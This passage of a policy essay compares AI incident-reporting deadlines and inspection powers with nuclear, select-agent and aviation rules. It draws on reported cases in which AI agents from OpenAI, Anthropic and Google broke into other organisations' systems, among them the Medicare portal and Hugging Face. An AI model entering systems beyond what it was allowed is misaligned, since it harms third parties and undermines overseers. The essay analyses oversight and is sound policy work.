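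After OpenAI sent the notice, there was a further delay that no reporting deadline covers. OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they saw the e-mail almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness after the weekend, on Tuesday 15 September. That afternoon they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, and 34 minutes later they took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the e-mail.

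The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach, and Services Australia's handling accounted for five to six of those days. The NRC avoids most of this delay by giving operators a dedicated telephone line to an operations centre. A legislature that sets a deadline in hours has to pay for someone to answer at night, or reports will just wait with the government instead of the developer.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident, but did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents, quotes the recommendations in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another is to look at ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for those who disclose them. Ministers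 called the disclosure of the incident "inadequate".

According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent had broken no current Australian law, and the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The length of the future reporting period is still undecided.

### Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google

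The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part before the end of the month. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI, which took nine days from the start of the attack to detect its own involvement, a much shorter delay than in Australia.

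This order of events is a problem for a reporting duty that falls only on developers. Between 16 and 20 July, the organisation that knew about the attack had no duty to report it under the AI laws, and the developer that would have had to report it did not yet know that its agents were responsible. California lets members of the public, including victims, report critical safety incidents. However, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

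Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest events were then between 91 and 120 days old, depending on the day in April, which is longer than the delay that angered the Australian government. In September, Google confirmed a breach that dated from May, between 93 and 152 days earlier. Both gaps run from the event to a public statement, so they do not show when any government first learned of the breaches, or how much of the time was spent on detection and how much on assessment.

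### Would anyone have had to report?

A deadline applies only if a report is owed, and under SB 53 the developer probably did not owe one in any of these cases. The published accounts describe no death or bodily injury, which two of the four kinds of critical safety incident require, and nothing close to a catastrophic risk. Albanese described the Medicare breach as minor.

Deception is the closest fit, but a poor one, because the agent must have deceived its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Breaking into somebody else's computer does not by itself meet that description. The statute exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception, so an agent's taking part in some other test would not excuse the developer.

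New York's current definition has the same wording. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 was broader. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Medicare breach would arguably have met the first half of that test. It is debatable whether one visit to a statistics portal is evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but a developer that had seen the same conduct in July would have found the increased risk harder to deny.

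The European Code is the most likely to cover these events because it does not require an injury, but a developer could argue that a minor breach was not serious.

The older rules would apply only by analogy. A model that gets into another organisation's systems resembles a release under the select agent rules, or a condition that a reactor's safety analysis did not cover under the nuclear rules. In aviation, reporting would depend on whether the regulator had listed such events.

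The table shows when reports would have been due if each rule had applied, counting from the day the developer had recorded or traced the event. For Anthropic, the count starts on the day of disclosure, so those deadlines are the latest possible. Google is missing because the public dates are too vague. Where a rule has two steps, the table shows both deadlines.

| Rule | Would it have applied? | Medicare portal (recorded by 12 August) | Hugging Face (traced 20 July) | Anthropic (disclosed 30 July) |
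|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.72, reactors | By analogy | 19 June from the occurrence; 12 August from discovery | 11 July from the occurrence; 20 July from discovery | April from the occurrence; 30 July from discovery |
| 42 CFR 73.19, select agents | By analogy | 12 August; form by 19 August | 20 July; form by 27 July | 30 July; form by 6 August |
| Regulation 376/2014, aviation | By analogy, if listed | 15 August to the company; 18 August to the authority | 23 July; 26 July | 2 August; 5 August |
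| SB 53 | Probably not | 27 August | 4 August | 14 August |
| RAISE Act, in force from 2027 | Probably not | 15 August | 23 July | 2 August |
| EU Code of Practice | If the breach was serious | 17 August | 25 July | 4 August |
| What happened | | Notice on 10 September | Public acknowledgement in July | Public disclosure on 30 July |

Even SB 53, which has the slowest deadline in the table, would have required notice two weeks before Services Australia received it. But the strictest and slowest deadlines are only 15 days apart when counted from discovery. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, so a legislator who wants governments to hear sooner would gain more by speeding up detection than by cutting the deadline from 15 days to three.

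A notice under SB 53 might also never have reached the Australian government. The statute lets California pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. New York's office may, but need not, pass them to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include Services Australia. The owner of the system that the model entered has the most use for the warning, but neither state requires the developer to notify that owner.

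From 1 January 2027, California must publish annual reports with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. These should provide the first comprehensive evidence of how developers interpret these definitions. New York's reports start a year later. If California's first report contains nothing resembling the breaches of 2026, developers presumably concluded that those breaches did not meet the definitions.

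### Early reports are often wrong

The usual argument for a longer deadline is that early reports are less accurate. A developer that reports on the first day may name the wrong model, undercount the victims or raise a false alarm. Reactor operators withdraw some of their notices for such reasons.

The Australian case suggests that waiting improves accuracy less than one might hope. In September, three months after the event, Marles said that the agent's contacts with three other Australian websites appeared to have been "entirely normal". An intelligence agency was helping to investigate by then. According to the later Information Age timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A government that insisted on an agreed account before accepting a report would have waited until at least November.

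Delay can also destroy evidence. According to act legal's summary, the European Commission reasons that information about the lead-up to an incident is scattered and short-lived, and that companies may overwrite it before they realise they need it. An early notice lets the recipient save its own logs, which the developer can't do for it.

But early notice shifts some of the checking to the recipient. Services Australia spent about four days confirming the weakness, with help from its penetration testers, even though OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A notice with less evidence might have taken longer to confirm, especially in an inbox that also receives hoaxes. If developers reported every suspicion immediately, officials could spend most of their time on false alarms.

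Confidentiality makes an early mistake less damaging to the developer. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, whereas the NRC posts event notifications on its website. A developer that reports on Monday that it suspects the wrong model, then corrects the report on Thursday, would not necessarily be embarrassed in public.

OpenAI's framework for publishing cases of misaligned behaviour, released on 16 September, mixes up two kinds of notice that should be separate. According to press reports that Australian officials circulated, it allows six business days to publish cases that are ready and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", for which OpenAI promises an initial notice "as soon as possible". On the 12-day track, counting from 12 August, the Medicare case would have become public on 28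 August.

There is good reason to publish third-party cases later, because an article about an unrepaired weakness could help the next intruder. That does not justify delaying a private message to the owner, the only one who can repair the weakness. The officials had the opposite worry and wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A law could meet both concerns by setting a short deadline for the private notice and a longer one for any publication, with a final date after which neither side can block it.

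### A short notice, then a full report

The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister responsible for technology, said an incident report should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report had failed on all three counts. A single document can rarely be both timely and complete. The reactor and select agent rules solve this by calling for a short notice of what the reporter already knows, then a full report after it has investigated. The European Code does the same.

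The first notice should contain only what the recipient needs in order to act:

- the system affected and its owner;
- when the event began, and whether it is still going on;
- the model involved, if known, and whether the developer has stopped it;
- what the developer has not yet established;
- someone who can answer questions at any hour.

The full report would add the cause, the complete list of affected systems, corrections to the first notice and what the developer has changed. It should also give the dates when the event happened and when the developer discovered it, judged it reportable and sent the first notice. An agency could then calculate each delay for every developer and see whether late reports came from poor monitoring or from slow decisions about whether to report. MLex (2025) reports that the European Commission published a template for serious incidents with general-purpose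 models in November 2025. A common form like this would make the comparison easier.

OpenAI's e-mail to Services Australia was close to a reasonable first notice. It described the weakness and what the model had been able to reach, and offered a briefing. Most of it could probably have gone out in mid-August. Only the sentence saying that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records needed investigation, and in August the company could have written that it was still checking. Drafting probably didn't cause much of the delay, since the message was five paragraphs long and, according to a Guardian Australia report cited by Bot Mutiny, OpenAI used AI to help write it.

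The Hugging Face case gives some idea of how long the second step takes. OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack. The case was unusually prominent and had more people working on it than most incidents would, so a deadline much under 40 days would probably lead to a hurried full report.

### How short is short enough

Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between someone finding a software weakness and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, a 72-hour deadline gives an intruder plenty of time to exploit a weakness before its owner hears of it, and OpenAI's 29 days gave far more.

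But few recipients outside the nuclear industry could make use of a four-hour deadline. An AI developer may find an old breach while searching logs on a weekend, when the owner of the breached system is asleep in a distant time zone. Twenty-four hours gives the developer time to find the right person to tell while the owner can still do something. If the intrusion is continuing, the developer should stop the model and call at once.

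The deadline should start when a person has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, as in New York. There should also be a limit on how long a flagged record can wait for a person to review it. Developers can fairly object to starting the deadline when a program first flags a record, because a search like OpenAI's can turn up hundreds of suspicious records on the same day, and staff cannot investigate them all within 24 hours. Three days may be enough to determine whether a model entered a system without permission, but not to determine why.

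To reduce the detection delay, a law would have to require developers to search their logs at fixed intervals. An AI version of the aviation rule would need the same requirement. If a developer had searched every week, taken the full three days to assess a flagged record and the full 24 hours to send the notice, Services Australia would have heard about the breach by 30 June. This assumes that the search would have flagged the event, which is optimistic, because before July OpenAI may not have known what to look for. When a developer learns of a new kind of incident, it should therefore also search its older logs for similar cases, as OpenAI did.

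Any breach found that way should be reportable, however old it is. The NRC's three-year limit suits reactors because an old fault that has been repaired no longer threatens anyone. But a weakness that a model found in another organisation's computers can remain there long after the developer has retired the model.

The illustrative tiers can now have a starting point and a second deadline as well as a first.

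| Tier | Clock start | First notice | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: weights, unauthorised access or failed safeguards | Someone at the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that a trigger has been met; if the developer is still undecided, three days after a log search or outside tip flags the event | 24 hours, to the government and to the owner of any affected system | 45 days after the clock start |
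| 2: capability threshold reached or not ruled out | A responsible officer receives the information | Two days, and always before release | 45 days after the clock start |
| 3: unfinished evaluation | The developer first records a possible threshold crossing | 14 days | When the evaluation ends, with an update every 30 days until then |

Under these deadlines, OpenAI would have had to send Services Australia a first notice by 13 August, four weeks before it sent one, and a full report by 26 September. For Hugging Face, the first notice would have been due on 21 July and the full report on 3 September, eight days after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports.

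Companies might not fight this as hard as they fought the bills of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches caused by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*. As reported, neither statement commits the company to a number of days, and the Business Software Alliance's complaints about California's bill began with that number. Australia also expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. A developer has more reason to report on the first day if it keeps that protection even when the first notice contains an honest mistake.

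## What inspection can follow a report?

A report contains what the company knows and chooses to write down. Officials who want to check that account or look for a cause the company missed have to send someone. The NRC has a detailed procedure for deciding when an event justifies a reactive inspection, meaning one opened in response to that event rather than on a schedule.

### How the NRC decides whom to send

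Management Directive 8.3, which the NRC (2023) reissued in May 2023, offers three responses. For two of these, the special inspection and the more serious augmented inspection, the agency sends experts from the regional office that oversees the plant, sometimes with help from headquarters, other regions or contractors. Team members may have inspected the plant before.

For the most serious events, the NRC forms an incident investigation team. As far as possible, its members should have had no significant part in licensing or inspecting the plant involved. A senior manager leads the team and reports directly to the executive director for operations, who heads the NRC's staff. For events of extraordinary safety significance, a separate NRC directive, *Accident Investigation*, provides for a review group that reports to the commissioners.

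Staff first check the event against a list of criteria, such as the loss of a safety function, an unexpected interaction between systems, or a fault that other plants might share. If the event meets one, an analyst estimates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged, given the event and the equipment that was out of service at the time. Like the European aviation score, it measures what could have happened.

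The risk from a reactor trip depends on which safety equipment is working. In a simplified example, a trip leads to core damage only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails independently once in 100 attempts. The chance of core damage is then one in a million. If one safeguard was already out of service for repair, the chance is one in 10,000. The operator's first telephone call might be the same in both cases.

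The NRC's scale has boundaries at one in a million, one in 100,000, one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Below the lowest boundary, the agency normally sends nobody extra, and above the highest, it considers sending an incident investigation team. In between, the ranges for different responses overlap so that managers can choose a heavier or lighter response when the estimate is uncertain. The NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023) requires the regional office to involve headquarters at one in 100,000 or more. The NRC issued a newer edition in May 2025.

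In the earlier example, two emergency cooling pumps would not have run. The operator reports this within eight hours, and the loss of a safety function meets one of the criteria. Suppose the region's analyst then estimates the risk at three in 100,000. Analysts at headquarters make their own estimate, and the two groups try to agree. The regional administrator and two headquarters directors decide together whether to send an augmented team.

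The largest uncertainty may be how long the pumps had been broken. The risk from a hidden fault grows roughly in proportion to how long it lasts, so a six-month fault would carry about 180 times the risk of a one-day fault. The operator may not know how long it lasted when it first calls, and inspectors would go partly to find out.

For events that do not fit a probability model, the NRC relies on written criteria alone. It considers sending an incident investigation team if a reactor exceeds a safety limit, if the operator declares a site area emergency, or if the circumstances are "sufficiently complex, unique, or not well enough understood". It considers a special inspection if the operator fails to notify the authorities during a real emergency.

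An event notification that the NRC expects to cause heightened public or government concern is also a criterion for inspection. The criterion's wording closely follows the news release item on the reactor list. If the NRC drops that item, as its staff proposed in 2024, it will also lose much of its basis for inspecting on these grounds.

If the NRC has significant safety concerns, the regional administrator issues a letter that sets out the operator's commitments, so the investigation team doesn't have to rely on goodwill alone. The operator may have to leave failed equipment untouched, preserve its data, and keep the reactor shut down until the NRC agrees that it can restart. Stenographers transcribe the team's formal interviews.

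The team establishes causes but does not assess whether the operator broke NRC rules. An engineer can therefore explain a mistake to people who are not deciding on a fine, although other NRC staff may pursue any violation separately. The team must also consider whether the NRC itself acted adequately before and during the event.

The procedure has had problems. In an audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2023) recommended a better-defined screening process with worked examples. It also wanted staff to complete their screening forms in full and publish non-sensitive decisions whenever possible. In November 2024 the NRC decided to review the programme every five years. An AI agency should publish its reasons too, especially when it decides not to inspect, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell a harmless report from a neglected one.

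### The inspectors who are already at the plant

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. The NRC staff paper *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) lists daily observation, quick response to events and early detection of problems as benefits of resident inspectors.

If a reactor shuts down automatically because its water level is low, the operator has four hours to notify the NRC. A resident inspector can be in the control room the same day, read the instrument records and ask the crew what they saw. The inspector may also remember that a valve involved had stuck before, which the operator might not think relevant to its report. What the inspector learns reaches the NRC without passing through the company's managers or lawyers.

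In CNN's *Trump has undermined the agency*, an NRC employee told Ella Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had not found themselves. But two inspectors cannot be expert in everything from radiation protection to computer security. They depend on specialists from the regional office, and the NRC has just reduced those specialists' visits.

### The 2026 cuts to scheduled inspection

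Every American plant receives a baseline inspection, a fixed programme of scheduled checks. In February 2026 the NRC staff proposed cutting it from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year at a typical plant, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The commissioners approved most of the proposal on 25 March and changed two parts, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They decided on the security inspections separately, in April.

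| Inspection | Before | Staff proposal | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 280 hours a year | 175 hours every year | 175 hours every three years |
| Whether the plant finds and corrects its own problems | Four inspectors, every two years | No scheduled team | Two inspectors, every three years |
| Mock attacks that test the guards | 287 hours a year | 149 to 170 hours a year, with two exercises every three years | One exercise every three years; after the current cycle, the plant runs it and the NRC observes |
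| Cybersecurity | Every two years | Every three years | Every three years |

The reduction is usually given as 38%, as in the NRC's March fact sheet, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, but that figure describes the staff's proposal. Holding the engineering inspection every three years saves about another 117 hours a year. The smaller team that checks how plants correct their problems adds back 35, according to Obadina and Siwy's slides, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. With these changes, the total would be about 1,160 hours, a cut of around 42%, before counting the reduction from two mock attacks to one.

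The size of the cut also depends on the starting point. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* calls the staff's comparison somewhat misleading because inspection peaked near 2,400 hours a year between 2007 and 2012. The proposed 1,245 hours are 48% below that peak.

The staff argued mainly that plants have become safer. Events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years. Reactors have tripped about half as often since 2020 as in the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Since 2015, inspectors have made about 70% fewer findings above the lowest level of significance than in 2000 to 2014. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness produced few findings because the plants now managed these areas well.

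This is good evidence that the plants improved under the old level of inspection, but it cannot show how they will perform with much less inspection.

Matthew Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, added that engineering inspections should not be judged only by how serious their findings are. Inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, so a finding of low significance may mean they caught the problem early. He also feared that making so many changes at once could turn a proactive process into a reactive one.

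Both commissioners voted for the package, but they wanted to keep an annual engineering inspection until the NRC had reviewed the new programme. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the Commission still cut the inspection to once every three years, as its chairman, Ho Nieh, had urged. Crowell recalled a lesson of Three Mile Island, that the NRC had been too busy licensing new plants to watch the existing ones. The March decision directs staff to prepare inspectors for licensing work.

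Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told CNN that the United States no longer had an independent nuclear regulator. She pointed to Fukushima, where self-inspections had overlooked safety problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objected to phasing out NRC-led mock attacks.

The revised programme took effect on 1 July 2026, and its results will be hard to interpret. Inspectors' findings had already fallen from 489 in 2024 to 299 in 2025, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). The count would probably have fallen even if no plant had changed, because from July 2025 inspectors checked fewer items per inspection, and a government shutdown that autumn left some inspections undone. In April 2026 the NRC also raised the threshold for recording minor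 findings.

The agency is also losing staff. Crowell told senators in May that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026).

None of these decisions changed the rules for reactive inspection, but the staff plan to assess that programme next. With fewer scheduled visits, the NRC will depend more on operators' reports, and it may also stop requiring some of them. It would be safer to cut only the visits or only the reporting requirements until the effects are clear.

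In one of its smaller changes, the NRC stopped counting a problem of low to moderate significance towards stricter oversight if the plant discovered it itself. The plant still gets a follow-up inspection. The NRC hopes that this will encourage plants to look for such problems. An AI regulator could usefully treat a developer's own discoveries the same way.

### Fort Detrick and the power to stop work

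Select agent inspectors can enter a regulated site without warning and copy its records. Federal officials can also suspend a laboratory's registration, which makes further work with listed pathogens illegal.

They used this power in July 2019 against the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which studies Ebola and other dangerous agents. CDC ordered it to stop its select agent work after inspectors found it was not meeting the programme's standards. The laboratory said the causes included staff not following procedures, lapses in periodic retraining, and a system for decontaminating waste water that fell short of the requirements. A flood in 2018 had damaged the steam plant that previously sterilised the water. Some research resumed in November 2019 and the rest in 2020.

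Form 3 covers only thefts, losses and releases, so it does not cover a missed training course or a substandard treatment system that has not leaked. Inspectors can find such weaknesses before they lead to a reportable event.

Inspectors miss things too, as CDC inspectors did at Texas A&M after the *Brucella* exposure. They see a laboratory only on the days they visit and depend on records and staff for the rest.

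A legislature could give an AI agency a narrower power than CDC's without licensing developers. The agency could, for example, order a developer to stop running one model in one kind of test until investigators understand why the model broke out. Reactor operators accept a similar restriction when they agree not to restart before the NRC concurs.

### Why aviation has a separate investigator

After an American airliner crashes, the NTSB investigates, while the FAA remains responsible for the rules. The roles are split because the FAA certifies aircraft, approves airlines, and runs air traffic control, so it may have helped cause the crash. The NTSB was originally part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. In 1974 Congress made the NTSB a separate agency so that it could criticise the department freely.

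The collision near Reagan National shows why it matters whether investigators work for the regulator. FAA investigators might also have blamed the FAA's helicopter route, but they would have been judging their colleagues and superiors.

The NTSB chooses its own investigators and can legally enter the accident site and examine wreckage and records. It also needs the people who know the aircraft best, so it invites the manufacturer and airline to supply technical experts, who work under its direction. An AI investigator would need a similar arrangement, because few people outside a frontier developer understand its systems. The board's conclusions are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold facts.

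The NTSB has little power to change anything, in return for its independence. It makes recommendations, which the FAA can decline. A country with two agencies also has to pay two staffs. Thorough investigations are slow, too, and the NTSB did not announce its findings on the Reagan National collision until the following year.

The NRC's incident investigation team is a cheaper version of the same idea. Its members are new to the plant and must examine the agency's conduct, but they work for the agency and report to the head of its staff. This is probably good enough for most events, but it is weakest when the agency itself has made a serious mistake.

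### Who can inspect an AI developer

The incident provisions in California and New York give the state offices no inspectors and no right to enter a developer's premises or examine its systems.

The European Commission has more power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the AI Act. Its AI Office can run the evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts, so the developer does not choose its examiner. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

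A serious incident report could easily give the Commission a reason to conduct an evaluation, but the Commission does not have to act on it. Under the Act, it may conduct an evaluation if a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

Article 92 is also better suited to testing a model than to investigating a break-in. An investigator would want the agent's logs, the set-up of the test that went wrong, and interviews with the people who ran it. The Commission can demand documents and information under a separate article, but it would have to get them before the developer deleted anything.

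The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents prompted the most prominent outside investigation so far. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published reports on the attack in August 2026. No reporting duty required this work, and no law entitled either organisation to see OpenAI's records, so their access depended on the company's consent.

The NRC's criteria suggest how a government might have handled the same attack. Nobody could have calculated a probability of catastrophe, because there is no model of AI accidents comparable to a reactor's risk model, but the written criteria would still have applied. Other developers run similar agents in similar tests, so the fault might not have been OpenAI's alone. When the Medicare breach came to light, it would have counted as a repeated failure. The circumstances were also not well understood, which is enough by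 itself for the NRC to consider an incident investigation team.

An official team would have decided what to ask and what to publish. It would also have examined the government's role, which in the Medicare case includes an inbox that staff read once a day. But METR and Redwood know far more about AI agents than most government inspectors, and they could start without waiting for a legislature. An agency would be wise to appoint such people instead of trying to replace them.

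In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. The evaluators would be the closest AI equivalent of resident inspectors, since they would be present before anything went wrong and wouldn't need an incident report to bring them in. But because the pledge is voluntary, the company chooses, or at least approves, who comes and what they may see, and it can end the arrangement. A resident inspector works for the NRC and can call headquarters without the plant's permission.

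Embedded evaluators would be much more useful to a government if they had the right to report directly to an agency, access to logs as well as finished models, and a contract the developer could not cancel because of an unwelcome finding. Otherwise, evaluators who rely on a developer's cooperation for future work may hesitate to criticise it.

Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. An incident report does not trigger an annual audit, so a breach in February might not be independently examined until the next one. If developers hire their own auditors, as companies normally do for their accounts, the auditors also have an incentive to keep the developer as a client. Audits are still good at finding what the Fort Detrick inspectors found, such as procedures that staff have stopped following. An auditor could also compare a sample of the developer's internal incident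 records with its reports to the government, which would expose some of the incidents it had not reported.

### Is a report of any use if nobody can check it?

Sceptics of notification can argue that a report nobody verifies is only a company's statement about itself. Officials at Texas A&M knew about infected workers but did not tell GAO staff who asked them directly. The infections came to light because an outside group obtained the documents. CDC then sent 18 investigators, and their inspection revealed that three vials were missing. Boeing knew about the faulty alert on the 737 MAX for more than a year and judged it unimportant. Even if Boeing had reported the fault promptly, its report would have contained that judgement, and someone at the FAA would have had to question it.

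Companies also write different reports when they expect an inspection. A nuclear operator has little to gain by leaving out an embarrassing detail if it knows a resident inspector has already seen the control room. If no one can check, an AI developer can describe an intrusion as brief and contained, and the agency has to accept that description.

But some reports are useful as soon as somebody reads them. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in the Medicare portal by checking its own system, without inspecting OpenAI. The owner of a breached system, or another developer that might have the same fault, can often check a warning against its own records.

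Aviation relies mostly on reports that no inspector follows up in person. This works because reporters are protected and so have little reason to lie, and because one false report among thousands has little effect on the overall pattern.

The claim is therefore too strong. A government can use an unverified report to warn others and notice trends, but if the only people who know the facts would lose money by disclosing them, it cannot use the report to establish the cause of a serious incident or decide whether a dangerous model is safe to release. A frontier developer is in this position when it has just lost its weights or is about to launch a model near a threshold.

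The number of inspections can be small. The NRC sends no extra inspectors when the estimated risk is low, and doing so would waste their time. It matters more that the agency could inspect after any report and that developers cannot predict which reports will lead to an inspection. A legislature that can't yet afford inspectors should still pass a notification duty, since the warnings alone are worth having. But the same law should include the right to inspect, because developers will resist that right more strongly once an agency has a particular incident in mind.

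Inspection need not be expensive. The old nuclear programme's 2,018 hours of direct inspection per plant each year is roughly one person's working year, not counting preparation and writing. At that rate, six frontier developers would need about six or seven inspectors. It may be harder to find people who understand the systems and would accept a government salary than to pay for the positions.

### Follow-up for the illustrative tiers

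The table assigns a response to each tier, on the assumption that an agency can appoint outside experts and require a developer to preserve evidence. Neither state's incident provisions grant these powers.

| Tier | After every report | When inspectors go in | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: weights, unauthorised access or failed safeguards | Officials call the developer the same day and order it to keep the logs, the model version and the test set-up | The developer cannot explain the event, other developers may share the fault, or the owner of an affected system gives a conflicting account | Agency staff and experts whom the agency appoints; a separate investigator if someone has died or the agency's own conduct is in question |
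| 2: capability threshold reached or not ruled out | Officials read the test results and ask for any that are missing | The results depend on the scoring method, or the developer plans to release the model before finishing its tests | Testers whom the agency appoints, with access to the model both with and without its usual safeguards |
| 3: unfinished evaluation | Officials read each 30-day update | The developer misses an update, or the agency picks the case at random | Agency staff |

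The order to preserve evidence is the most urgent item and the least burdensome. Developers may overwrite logs within weeks, and they update models often. Without the order, an inspector who arrives a month later might test a different model from the one that caused the incident.

Under the second tier, the agency's testers would sometimes finish after customers had the model, unless the law let the agency delay a release. No outside team could have repeated the tests on Astra in the two days between OpenAI's declaration and the first release. Late results could still lead the developer to tighten its safeguards. Legislators who want the results before release would have to set a waiting period, perhaps two weeks, with a fixed end so that a slow agency could not block a model indefinitely. That would be a limited form of licensing, and they should debate it openly as one.
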